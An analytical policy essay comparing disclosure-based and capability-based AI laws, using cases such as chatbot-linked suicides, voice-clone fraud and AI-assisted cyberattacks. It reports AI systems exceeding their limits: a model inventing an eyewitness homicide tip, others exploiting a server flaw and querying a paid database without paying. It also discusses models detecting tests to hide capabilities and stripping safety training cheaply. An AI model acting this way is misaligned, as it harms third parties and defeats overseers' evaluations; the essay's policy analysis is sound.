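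According to Reason, the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company that tests its model and finds a listed trait knows it possesses an illegal system, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody run the test. Punishing recklessness weakens that incentive, since a company that ignores an obvious risk can be reckless without knowing the result, but it doesn't reduce the legal risk for people who test honestly.

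The sponsors probably don't mind that their bill covers existing systems, because they think the industry has already gone too far. Sanders told reporters that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, "it is irresponsible in my view to allow them to ...". He compared the possible catastrophe to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Casar argued that no other industry runs on voluntary commitments based on each company's own tolerance for risk. Anthropic's change of policy in February lends some support to his argument. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

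Even so, the list seems to reach further than the sponsors' case for it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The pause exempts models below 10^25 operations, but the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, applies to any system, and even a small model on a laptop can deceive someone. Sanders and Casar wrote in their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command. A rule that let companies fix a model before it became illegal would fit that aim better than a flat ban on possessing it.

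Some people who share the sponsors' worries don't support the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but asked for "a more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, written before the sponsors released the bill's text, Marcus (2026) wants an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, AI that designs better AI, which he thinks some Republicans might support. *Reason* points out that the existing bill uses the term only once and never defines it.

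### Late results and uncertain scores

Tests of a finished model come too late for some purposes, such as deciding whether a company must guard the model against theft during training. But developers can test partly trained versions, and California's advisers recommended in November that independent testers do so. If a developer's previous model came close to a capability threshold, the developer should also assume that a stronger successor will cross it and prepare before training starts.

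A harder problem is that the score depends on the tester's effort. The UK institute improved its results by up to 59% just by letting models use more tokens. If a law set its threshold at some number of steps in a simulated attack and let the developer choose the token limit, the developer could keep a model under the threshold by choosing a low limit. Legislators or a regulator would need to set the token limit, the tools and the number of attempts, and revise them as computing gets cheaper.

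Safeguards complicate this further because once a company publishes a model's parameters, other people can retrain it to remove them. Toh and Jain cite one case in which researchers undid the safety training of a Meta model for less than $200 of computing. Testing whether the original model refuses requests would reveal almost nothing about those copies. Sanders and Casar's summary addresses this problem by including systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach superintelligence. That is the right idea, but the rule would also need to specify how large a modification budget counts as "easily".

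Luck matters too. Suppose the line were a 50% chance of completing the institute's attack, and a model succeeded in three attempts out of ten. A model whose true rate was exactly 50% would do that badly or worse about one time in six:

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 1,024 ≈ 0.17

So the result doesn't clearly show whether the model meets the legal threshold. More attempts would help, but each one costs money, and in biology a single attempt may take a person weeks in a laboratory.

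Some models can also detect a test and behave differently during it, which helps explain why S. 2938 lists hiding true capabilities among the incidents it covers.

If legislators publish the exact test questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and can also train a model to score low. If the questions stay secret, a company can't be sure in advance whether the law covers its model. Virology questions may have to stay secret anyway, because good ones could reveal dangerous information. A rule based on training compute avoids this dilemma, since a company can know exactly what the rule is and still find it hard to get around.

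### Measuring against the frontier

Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. When every leading model scores close to 100%, the test can't be used to tell which is the most capable or how far any of them exceeds the level it measures. No model had finished the institute's 32-step attack in March, but one had by April. A threshold written into a statute in 2024 might by now cover dozens of models or rely on a test that nobody still runs.

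A legal trigger can avoid a fixed score by defining capability relative to other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best current performance. The EU's definition is also relative, so a model like Grok 3 can drop out of the class once others overtake it. Under California's law, it can't drop out this way.

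A relative definition, which covers only the most capable models at a given time, works well if the concern is what nobody has seen before. But a model doesn't have to be the best in the world to help someone make a pathogen. If it can give that help in 2027, it can still give it in 2030, when a relative definition would have released its developer from any duties. A law about weapons therefore needs a fixed threshold, even though choosing one is difficult.

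Relative definitions also require a way to compare models, and a company can't test its rivals' unreleased ones. A standard like "a year behind" is easier to apply to released models, which everyone can run through the same tests. Even then, one model may lead in mathematics and trail in biology, and somebody has to decide how much each subject counts.

### Who runs the test?

Brundage and colleagues think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They want independent auditors to have secure access to information that companies don't publish, including how they trained a model and allocated computing power. They write that most outside assessments currently rely on public information. When a developer grants deeper access, it can usually influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the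 public can read.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much an auditor takes on trust. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information and look at the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet.

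Deception is a serious risk when a test decides whether a law applies, because a company has more to gain by deceiving an auditor who can exempt it than one who is checking on duties it will have either way. If auditors can't yet rule out deception, a regulator shouldn't treat a low score as proof that a model is harmless. A high score is more trustworthy, because few companies would fake evidence that brings them under stricter rules. An outside test is therefore better suited to bringing models under the law than to exempting them.

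How quickly a model can be classified depends partly on who tests it. Toh and Jain compare three arrangements. Developers could classify their own models, which is fast but unverified. Regulators could set thresholds in law, which has authority but is slow and coarse. Or an independent body could certify each model against published tests. Toh and Jain prefer the third and suggest national AI safety institutes as the certifiers. That would give a small group of experts considerable power over which companies have legal duties, so the companies would presumably want a right of appeal, which would slow the process.

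Even a good auditor's finding may not last. Companies change the model, the software around it and the tools it can use, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. A company that gave its chatbot a web browser might then need a new test before anyone could say whether the law applied.

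## Which real harms does each approach reach, and which escape both?

A law can cover a company without addressing a particular harm. California's SB 53 covers OpenAI, for example, but did not require it to report the break-in at Hugging Face. So for each recorded harm, we need to establish whether a law applies and whether obeying it would have prevented the harm or only labelled it.

The table uses the laws in force in December 2026 and the state laws that take effect in 2027, even for harms that happened earlier.

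| Harm | System | Does a presentation law apply? | Does a capability law apply? | Would obeying the law prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice tricks someone into paying | Small voice tool | Yes | No | Yes, but a swindler won't obey it |
| A teenager dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot | Assistant or companion | Yes, in some states | In the EU, if the model is large enough | A notice wouldn't; a ban on encouraging suicide might |
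| An adult becomes dependent on a chatbot | Assistant or companion | Usually | Not in a way that addresses dependence | Probably not, since most laws give adults only notices and reminders |
| An agent sends police a false murder tip | Small model with web access | No | Probably not | No relevant duty exists |
| Criminals break into networks with AI agents | Open or illegally resold models | No | To some of the models | Sometimes, if the developer restricts the model before release |
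| Software unfairly rejects a job applicant | Scoring or language model | No | Rarely | No |
| A chatbot that admits to being AI changes voters' minds | Almost any good language model | Yes, and the chatbot complies | In the EU, if the model is large enough | A notice wouldn't; an EU risk assessment might reduce it |

### Voice-clone fraud

In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida, answered a call from a woman who sounded like her daughter. The caller was crying and said she had injured a pregnant woman in a car crash. A man posing as a lawyer then asked for $15,000 in cash for bail, and Brightwell gave it to a courier. The family discovered the fraud when they reached the real daughter. They believe the caller cloned the daughter's voice from online videos, which is hard to prove once a call is over.

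The official loss figures don't isolate voice cloning either. The Federal Trade Commission reports that Americans lost $2.95 billion to impostor scams in 2024, but that includes scams that used fake emails or human actors. The FBI counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of almost $900 million, or roughly $40,000 each. Its total includes investment scams and other frauds, and leaves out victims who never suspected AI.

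No capability law comes close to covering the tools. Chatterbox, a free voice cloner from the company Resemble AI, has about 500 million parameters, and its developers trained it on about 500,000 hours of speech. At 25 tokens per second, that is 4.5 × 10^10 tokens, so one pass through the data takes:

6 × (5 × 10^8) × (4.5 × 10^10) ≈ 1.4 × 10^20

That is about a millionth of California's threshold.

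Presentation laws apply to scam calls made with synthetic voices. The Federal Communications Commission's ruling covers calls with artificial voices, and the EU requires the toolmaker to mark synthetic audio. Disclosure would prevent this harm if criminals complied, because a caller who announced that the voice was synthetic would get no money. Chatterbox adds an inaudible watermark by default, but a user can delete the code that adds it, and ordinary phones don't check for watermarks.

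As with the Grok images, the maker of a voice-cloning tool is better placed to prevent the harm. Consumer Reports found in 2025 that four of the six voice-cloning products it examined had no technical way to confirm that the speaker had agreed to be cloned. The EU's marking rule doesn't require such a check. A consent check wouldn't stop someone who runs open software at home, but it would make the most convenient services harder to misuse.

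### Deaths linked to chatbots

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother sued, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. Companion laws describe this kind of product, which has a persona and keeps up a relationship with the user. The app displayed a reminder that everything its characters said was made up. In late 2025 Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations with its characters, a much stronger measure than a disclosure.

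New York's Assembly sponsor cited the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who used ChatGPT, which had no fictional persona. He started using it for homework in 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had violated the terms of use by evading its safeguards.

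If both accounts are accurate, referrals to a crisis line were not enough. ChatGPT apparently gave these referrals, which all twelve state laws require, repeatedly while the dangerous conversation continued. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. New York's October 2026 law addresses the alleged conduct more directly because it bans features that promote suicide or encourage secrecy with minors. Levy reports that the penalties could include shutting down a chatbot.

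An older law on companion chatbots might have missed ChatGPT because it was a general assistant. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* distinguishes humanlike design, such as a name or emotional language, from the human qualities that users see in a system. Users can supply much of the relationship themselves. New York's broad definition covers ChatGPT whether the relationship comes mainly from its design or from the user.

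Neither death would count as a catastrophe under the American capability laws. California's threshold is more than 50 casualties from a single incident, so even 60 suicides linked to 60 separate conversations wouldn't qualify. The EU's rules reach further because developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents, which can include one person's death. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-4o, the model Raine used, took 4 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold for such models. Developers would report a death only after it happened, but the report could help prevent another.

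### Dependence among adults

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The same share, possibly including some of the same people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused the problems, because many people are already lonely or distressed when they turn to a chatbot.

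In a four-week experiment with 981 participants, Fang and colleagues (2025) compared a text chatbot with two voice versions, one neutral and one more expressive. People who chose to use the chatbot more reported greater loneliness and dependence, whichever version they had. The voice versions did not produce more dependence overall, and at moderate levels of use they seemed to have slightly better outcomes than text. Loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it, so the study doesn't establish what a law should target. Still, its results weigh against treating a humanlike manner as the main danger, as some laws do.

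For adults, the American laws rely mostly on notices and reminders. Experiments on AI labels give little reason to expect such messages to end anyone's attachment to an AI. China's ban on inducing emotional dependence addresses the harm directly, but a regulator would have to distinguish a service that causes dependence from one that attracts people who are already isolated.

### The eight states' case against OpenAI

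On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which also reports that dozens of private suits were already under way. Florida had sued in June.

The suits cover both kinds of harm. The states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT excessively agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others. Arizona says ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents or friends. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states also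 accuse OpenAI of creating rogue models that hacked other companies and lied to users.

The eight states are suing under consumer-protection statutes, which prohibit deceptive business practices whether or not AI is involved. Of the eight, only Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska are among the twelve states with chatbot laws, and their laws don't take effect until 2027. None of the eight has a law on frontier models like California's.

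The deception they allege also differs from the kind that a chatbot notice corrects. The Arizona Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, describes its suit as being about ChatGPT's safety. A user could know that ChatGPT is software and still wrongly believe that OpenAI had tested it adequately.

The states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, along with penalties and damages. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want to restrict self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values. That request would regulate a capability through a consumer case. It looks the hardest to win because a court would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment. Courts are more familiar with the kind of evidence needed to show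 that a company misled parents.

OpenAI answers that it has built protections for young users, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August. All the alleged harms may predate that version. Common Sense Media said in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended, so the states may argue that the danger continues. The suits came after the alleged injuries, but an order to change ChatGPT could protect later users.

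### A false tip from a small model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) places Claude Haiku 4.5 in the company's "small, fast model class". On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had the model inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information to the police, the model filled in a form about a real killing.

In a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, Anthropic's Claude model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the page gave no description of a suspect. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip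 went to spam and investigators never received it.

Here a machine posed as a human witness, yet none of the presentation laws seems to apply. The chatbot laws protect people who are talking to a chatbot. The person using the model was at Anthropic, and a detective who reads a web form days later isn't in a conversation with it. California's 2019 bot law covers deception about sales and votes, not about murders. Even a law requiring the model to identify itself to everyone would have applied only if it covered text in a form, where no company can display a banner.

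The capability laws probably didn't apply either. Anthropic hasn't published the model's training compute, so the model, though small, could in principle have crossed a threshold. But the tip didn't kill or injure anyone or involve deceiving the developer, so it wouldn't have been a critical safety incident under California law. Pennsylvania's older law against false reports applies only if someone knowingly gives the police false information. Nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip, and Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone.

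Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police about ten days later. Police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A deadline like California's would have changed nothing, because it allows 15 days from discovery. A duty to monitor agents on the open internet might have led Anthropic to find the tip on the first night, and an instruction never to submit a form might have prevented it.

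The same report describes more capable models doing things that are easier to recognize as hacking. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw to run commands on a university's server, and Claude Mythos 5 used an access token to query a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal. If so, California's incident rule wouldn't cover them either, even if the models exceeded its compute threshold.

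### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) explains how organizations can defend themselves. Attackers are using software frameworks that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security teams built these frameworks to test their own defences. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers combine them with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

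The best-known framework is currently Artex. Attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The agents look for ordinary mistakes, such as a forgotten key that gives access to a company's data. They work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run.

Presentation laws don't help against AI agents that guess passwords. Such an agent doesn't need to pass as human, and labeling the attack as AI-generated wouldn't protect the victim.

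Capability laws have a better claim to cover the harm, but they miss it in several ways. An open model can be useful to attackers and still fall below every threshold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. The framework adds to what the model can do, but it doesn't count as training compute. With resold access, the attacker gets in through somebody else's account, even though the model may well be above a threshold and its developer may have tested it carefully.

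The state laws also apply their damage thresholds to single incidents. If attackers used the same model for 10,000 break-ins that cost $200,000 each, the total would be $2 billion. That is twice California's threshold for a catastrophe, but each break-in would fall far below it.

A capability test would help only if it measured the right thing. The NCSC says the frameworks exploit no new weaknesses and give typical attackers nothing they couldn't already get. A test of how much faster or more cheaply an attacker could work would therefore show more cause for concern than a test for entirely new forms of attack, which might show little. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency, but doubts that it will fundamentally change their goals.

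Such a test could prevent attacks if it led a developer to withhold a dangerous open model or remove some of its abilities. Once the model's parameters are public, neither the developer nor a regulator can recall every copy. The NCSC says good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, so the organizations under attack control much of the available protection.

### A rejected job application

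Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used software from Workday, a maker of personnel systems, and says all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday for discrimination. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Workday denies that its software discriminates.

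An applicant in this position may never see the software, let alone mistake it for a person. The software may also be tiny. Fitting a scoring formula with 1,000 parameters to a million old applications would take about 6 × 10^9 operations per pass through the data, which a phone can do in about a second.

Language models can also discriminate when screening résumés. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) changed only the names on real résumés and had three models match them to job descriptions. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the comparisons and names associated with women in 11%. All three were built on a model with about seven billion parameters. A developer would have to train a model of that size on nearly 240 trillion tokens to reach even the EU's compute threshold.

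A capability law wouldn't usefully address a hiring model's downgrading of older applicants, even if the model were a frontier model. Its developer would have to plan for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and could do all of that well while the discrimination continued. A notice that software made the decision wouldn't get a rejected applicant the job, but it would give them a better chance of challenging the decision. Discrimination law already applies, whether a person or software made the decision.

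### Persuasion by a chatbot that says what it is

Fraud depends on a lie about who is speaking, but a chatbot can persuade people who know it is an AI. Lin and colleagues (2025) had more than 2,300 Americans discuss the 2024 presidential election with an AI that argued for one of the candidates. The participants knew it was an AI. Among likely Trump voters, the version that supported Kamala Harris moved opinion 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier studies had measured for political advertisements. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

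Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in Britain, with almost 77,000 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. These participants also knew they were talking to AI. When the researchers combined the methods that worked best, the AI moved people by about 16 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by about 26. A month after one of the experiments, roughly 40% of the effect remained.

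These effects were measured in paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation. Outside an experiment, most people would leave the conversation or never start it, so the effect of a real campaign could be much smaller.

Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some people that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount in both groups. The result also shows that persuasion isn't always a harm, since people benefit when a chatbot uses good evidence to talk them out of a false belief.

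The worrying finding in the British study is that the most persuasive AI filled its answers with factual claims, about 30% of which were inaccurate. A voter who sees a notice that the speaker is a machine still won't know which claims to ignore.

Although persuasion depends on ability, a capability law that relies on training compute would be poor at finding the persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much compute made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Extra training aimed at persuasion made Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, about as persuasive as GPT-4o. Llama's original training used far less compute than any threshold, and the extra training added very little.

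European law reaches some of this harm, since the EU's code of practice covers harmful manipulation. The American state laws don't, because changing people's votes isn't a catastrophic risk as they define it. In April 2025, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities its safety framework tracks, and it now handles persuasion through other policies. A campaign that retrained a small open model could avoid all these checks while telling every voter that it was using AI.

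### How far the pattern holds

Presentation laws mostly regulate people's encounters with a machine or its output, so they are suited to addressing deception and attachment, which arise in those encounters. Capability laws mostly regulate developers before and after they release powerful models, and concentrate on rare but severe harm. An agent that talks to no user and does modest damage can fall outside both kinds of law, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did, and so can hiring software.

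Presentation laws do little about voice-clone fraud, even though it consists entirely of deception at the moment of contact, because they rely on the deceiver to comply. They work better against companies that want to stay in business, but a notice that the chatbot was an AI wouldn't have told Adam Raine anything he didn't know. The rules most likely to help someone like him restrict what any chatbot may do with a minor, and so depend less on how the chatbot presents itself.

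The false tip isn't quite a case of an agent without a face, since the model wrote as an eyewitness. A law against machines posing as people could have covered it if the law had protected everyone who receives a message, not only chatbot users. More capable models can also cause harms that escape both approaches, since the Mythos models caused incidents too minor for a capability law to count.

The cyberattacks are a harder case for the capability approach because they are close to the harm it is meant to prevent. The laws are written for one enormous attack by an expensive model, but the danger comes from many small attacks by cheap ones. A lower compute threshold would cover more of these models, but each break-in would still fall short of a catastrophe.

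A table of recorded harms is also somewhat biased against capability laws. Nobody has recorded an AI-assisted attack that killed thousands of people, and if a safety test had stopped one, there would be no victims to list. Fraud and lost jobs, by contrast, leave complaints and court files. The table can show that capability laws do little about common harms, but not whether they reduce the chance of a rare disaster.

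## How do free-speech rights and federal pre-emption constrain each approach?

Courts in the United States can block a law under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, even if the law addresses a serious harm. Congress can also override, or pre-empt, state laws that affect interstate commerce. So far, the courts have mostly been an obstacle to presentation laws, while state laws on powerful models are at greater risk from Congress.

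### When are courts strict?

Judges usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that singles out speech by its subject or message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would do, and it usually loses. Rules that ignore the message, such as a volume limit for concerts in a park, face an easier test, as do rules on commercial speech. Lamo and Calo (2019) explain in *Regulating Bot Speech* that a rule on commercial speech survives if it directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary.

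Courts are generally as suspicious of laws that force people to speak as of laws that silence them. But in *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court let states require businesses to give customers purely factual and uncontroversial information about what they sell. The requirement must be reasonably related to a purpose such as preventing deception and can't be unduly burdensome.

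The notice "You are talking to an AI" is plainly factual, but a warning that a product harms its users is more open to dispute. The technology trade group NetChoice is challenging several state laws that require such warnings on social media. In its case against Minnesota's law, NetChoice (2026) argues that a state may not make a website deliver the government's preferred message, and cites a court order blocking a similar law in Colorado, which has appealed. In November 2026 the group also sued New York over what Foster (2026), in *NetChoice Sues New York*, calls state-scripted warnings. If NetChoice wins these cases, states should still be able to require a plain AI notice, but it would be harder for them to make chatbots warn about emotional dependence.

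### Bot labels and anonymous speakers

Lamo and Calo argue that requiring every bot to identify itself would raise free-speech problems because of the rule's breadth and how officials would enforce it, even though the rule wouldn't censor the bot's message or name the person behind it.

A rule requiring all bots to be labelled would cover art that depends on uncertainty about who is writing, such as @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted strange storylines and might or might not have been automated. The rule also wouldn't prevent much of the political harm, which comes from the number of accounts. Ten thousand labelled accounts can still make a candidate look popular or flood a hashtag with nonsense. The Knight First Amendment Institute adds that labelling laws won't help platforms find disguised bots faster, because identifying them is technically difficult.

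Legislators can fit the rule more closely to the harm by limiting it to bots used to influence elections. But the rule then singles out a subject, so the state can't defend it under the easier test for rules that apply regardless of what is said. Lamo and Calo still prefer narrow rules, each tied to a specific harm, and suggest starting with commercial bots.

Their most original argument concerns anonymity. Suppose an account keeps posting eccentric criticism of a local politician, who reports it to a prosecutor as an unlabelled bot. The prosecutor needs the operator's name to bring charges if the account is a bot, but if a person writes the posts, that person may have to come forward to prove it and lose their anonymity without having broken any law. The Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law in 1995 because it required names on campaign leaflets, so a state would struggle to justify making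 people identify themselves in this way. A platform could certify that a user is human without revealing who they are, but the prosecutor would not have to accept the certificate.

Lamo and Calo wrote in 2019 that a person suspected of being a bot might prove their humanity simply by holding a conversation. That defence is much weaker now that GPT-4.5 has passed for human more often than real people did in a controlled test. The problem hardly arises for companion apps, because the companies that run them are publicly known. A regulator can write to the company behind ChatGPT, for example. Under the newer chatbot laws, users may instead have to give up some anonymity by proving their age.

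### Election deepfakes in California and Minnesota

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political satire as "Mr Reagan", posted a video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it a parody. California's governor denounced the video and signed two laws on election deepfakes that September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. X and the satirical site The Babylon Bee later also sued.

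The table shows where the main challenges to deepfake laws stand.

| Law and challenger | Latest ruling | Ground | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's ban on deceptive election content (AB 2839); Kohls and others | Judge struck it down, August 2025 | First Amendment and vagueness | State can't enforce it against the challengers |
| California's removal duty for platforms (AB 2655); X, Kohls and others | Judge struck it down, August 2025 | Federal immunity for platforms | State has appealed |
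| Minnesota's election deepfake law; X | Judge dismissed part of the case, December 2025 | X lacked standing for that claim | State wants the amended case dismissed too |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law; Kohls and a state legislator | Appeals court refused an injunction, February 2026 | The legislator waited 16 months | No order blocks the law |
| Minnesota's ban on nudification tools; xAI | Appeals court put it on hold, October 2026 | None reported | xAI's suit continues |

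California's AB 2839 is the clearest defeat on free-speech grounds. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (Mendez, 2025), a federal judge ruled for the challengers without a trial. *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that he accepted protecting elections as a compelling interest but found that the state had not used the least restrictive means. California could instead have relied on fact-checking and on other people's replies. The law also let people who had not themselves been harmed sue.

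California argued that satirists could keep posting if they added a label. The judge thought a label would ruin the satire, and Kohls's lawyers said the required disclaimer was too large to fit on his videos. A labeling requirement can therefore be lawful for chatbots but unlawful for satire. The state also couldn't say whether Kohls's video broke the law, which helped persuade the judge that the law was too vague for anyone to follow.

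AB 2655 failed for a different reason: it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from most liability for what their users post and overrides conflicting state laws. The bill would have made large platforms remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The judge relied on Section 230 alone and left the First Amendment question open, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*. The challengers have since raised both arguments on appeal. Congress can make exceptions to its own statute, so Section 230 is much less of an obstacle to the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act's 48-hour removal duty than to a similar state requirement, though the act could still face a First Amendment challenge.

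Minnesota's election deepfake law has survived so far, but the courts have said little about its merits and haven't decided whether it is constitutional. The law bans spreading political deepfakes during voting and in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention. A challenger who sues before a law has been enforced generally needs standing, which here means a credible threat of prosecution. FindLaw reports that X failed to show this for its Section 230 claim, and the state argues that X still lacks standing, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. In the other suit, the appeals court held that a legislator had standing but had waited too long to ask for an emergency order, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026).

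### A ban on the tool

Minnesota's nudification ban is on hold, although a guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) pointed out in July that it should be easier to defend than a law on political speech. In 2020, the state's Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny and upheld a law against sharing real intimate images without consent.

The ban took effect on August 1, 2026. According to Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, it lets the attorney general seek up to $500,000 each time a company allows someone to use its service to nudify a picture. Kosseff describes this as strict liability, so a company can owe the money even if it took precautions and didn't know what the user was doing. xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against such pictures, but even good protections may be no defence if they occasionally fail.

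The Supreme Court rejected a similar rule for bookshops in 1959. A Los Angeles ordinance punished booksellers for stocking an obscene book even if they didn't know what was in it, and the Court reasoned that booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected. An image company facing $500,000 per failure might likewise block swimwear photographs and medical illustrations. But xAI's software makes the pictures, whereas booksellers don't write the books they sell. The state could probably remove the rule's main weakness by penalizing only companies that knew of the misuse or failed to take reasonable precautions.

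The trial judge, Donovan Frank, did not decide this question. On July 31 and again on September 4, he refused to block the ban, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) announced in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*. His September ruling found that xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. The state argues, in a motion described in MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026), that xAI can't sue on its users' behalf and has no relevant free-speech interest of its own. The appeals court nevertheless suspended the ban on October 2 while the case continues, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026), but this is not a final ruling that the ban is unconstitutional.

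### Companion chatbots and age checks

No court is known to have ruled on any of the twelve state chatbot laws, and whether a chatbot's words count as speech is unsettled. When Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI, the company argued that they do and that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 the judge let the case proceed, saying she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The case later settled, which left the question open.

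Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports the argument that users have a right to receive what a chatbot tells them. Without that right, a state could order chatbots to recognize only two genders, or to take its side on some other political question. This is a strong reason for courts to give chatbot output some protection, even if the chatbot itself has no rights.

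If they do, some parts of New York's October law would be more likely to survive than others. The ban on promoting suicide to minors serves an interest that any court would call compelling. The ban on offering minors personal opinions is much harder to defend, because it would stop a chatbot from telling a 17-year-old that *Hamlet* is better than *Macbeth*. FIRE, a free-speech group, compares chatbot bills to state social media laws, several of which courts have blocked.

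Courts have recently sided increasingly with the states on age checks, though. In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. Two months later it let Mississippi enforce age checks on social media while a challenge continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In March 2026 a federal appeals court said NetChoice had not shown that it would probably defeat California's requirement to estimate children's ages, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026). In June another federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media.

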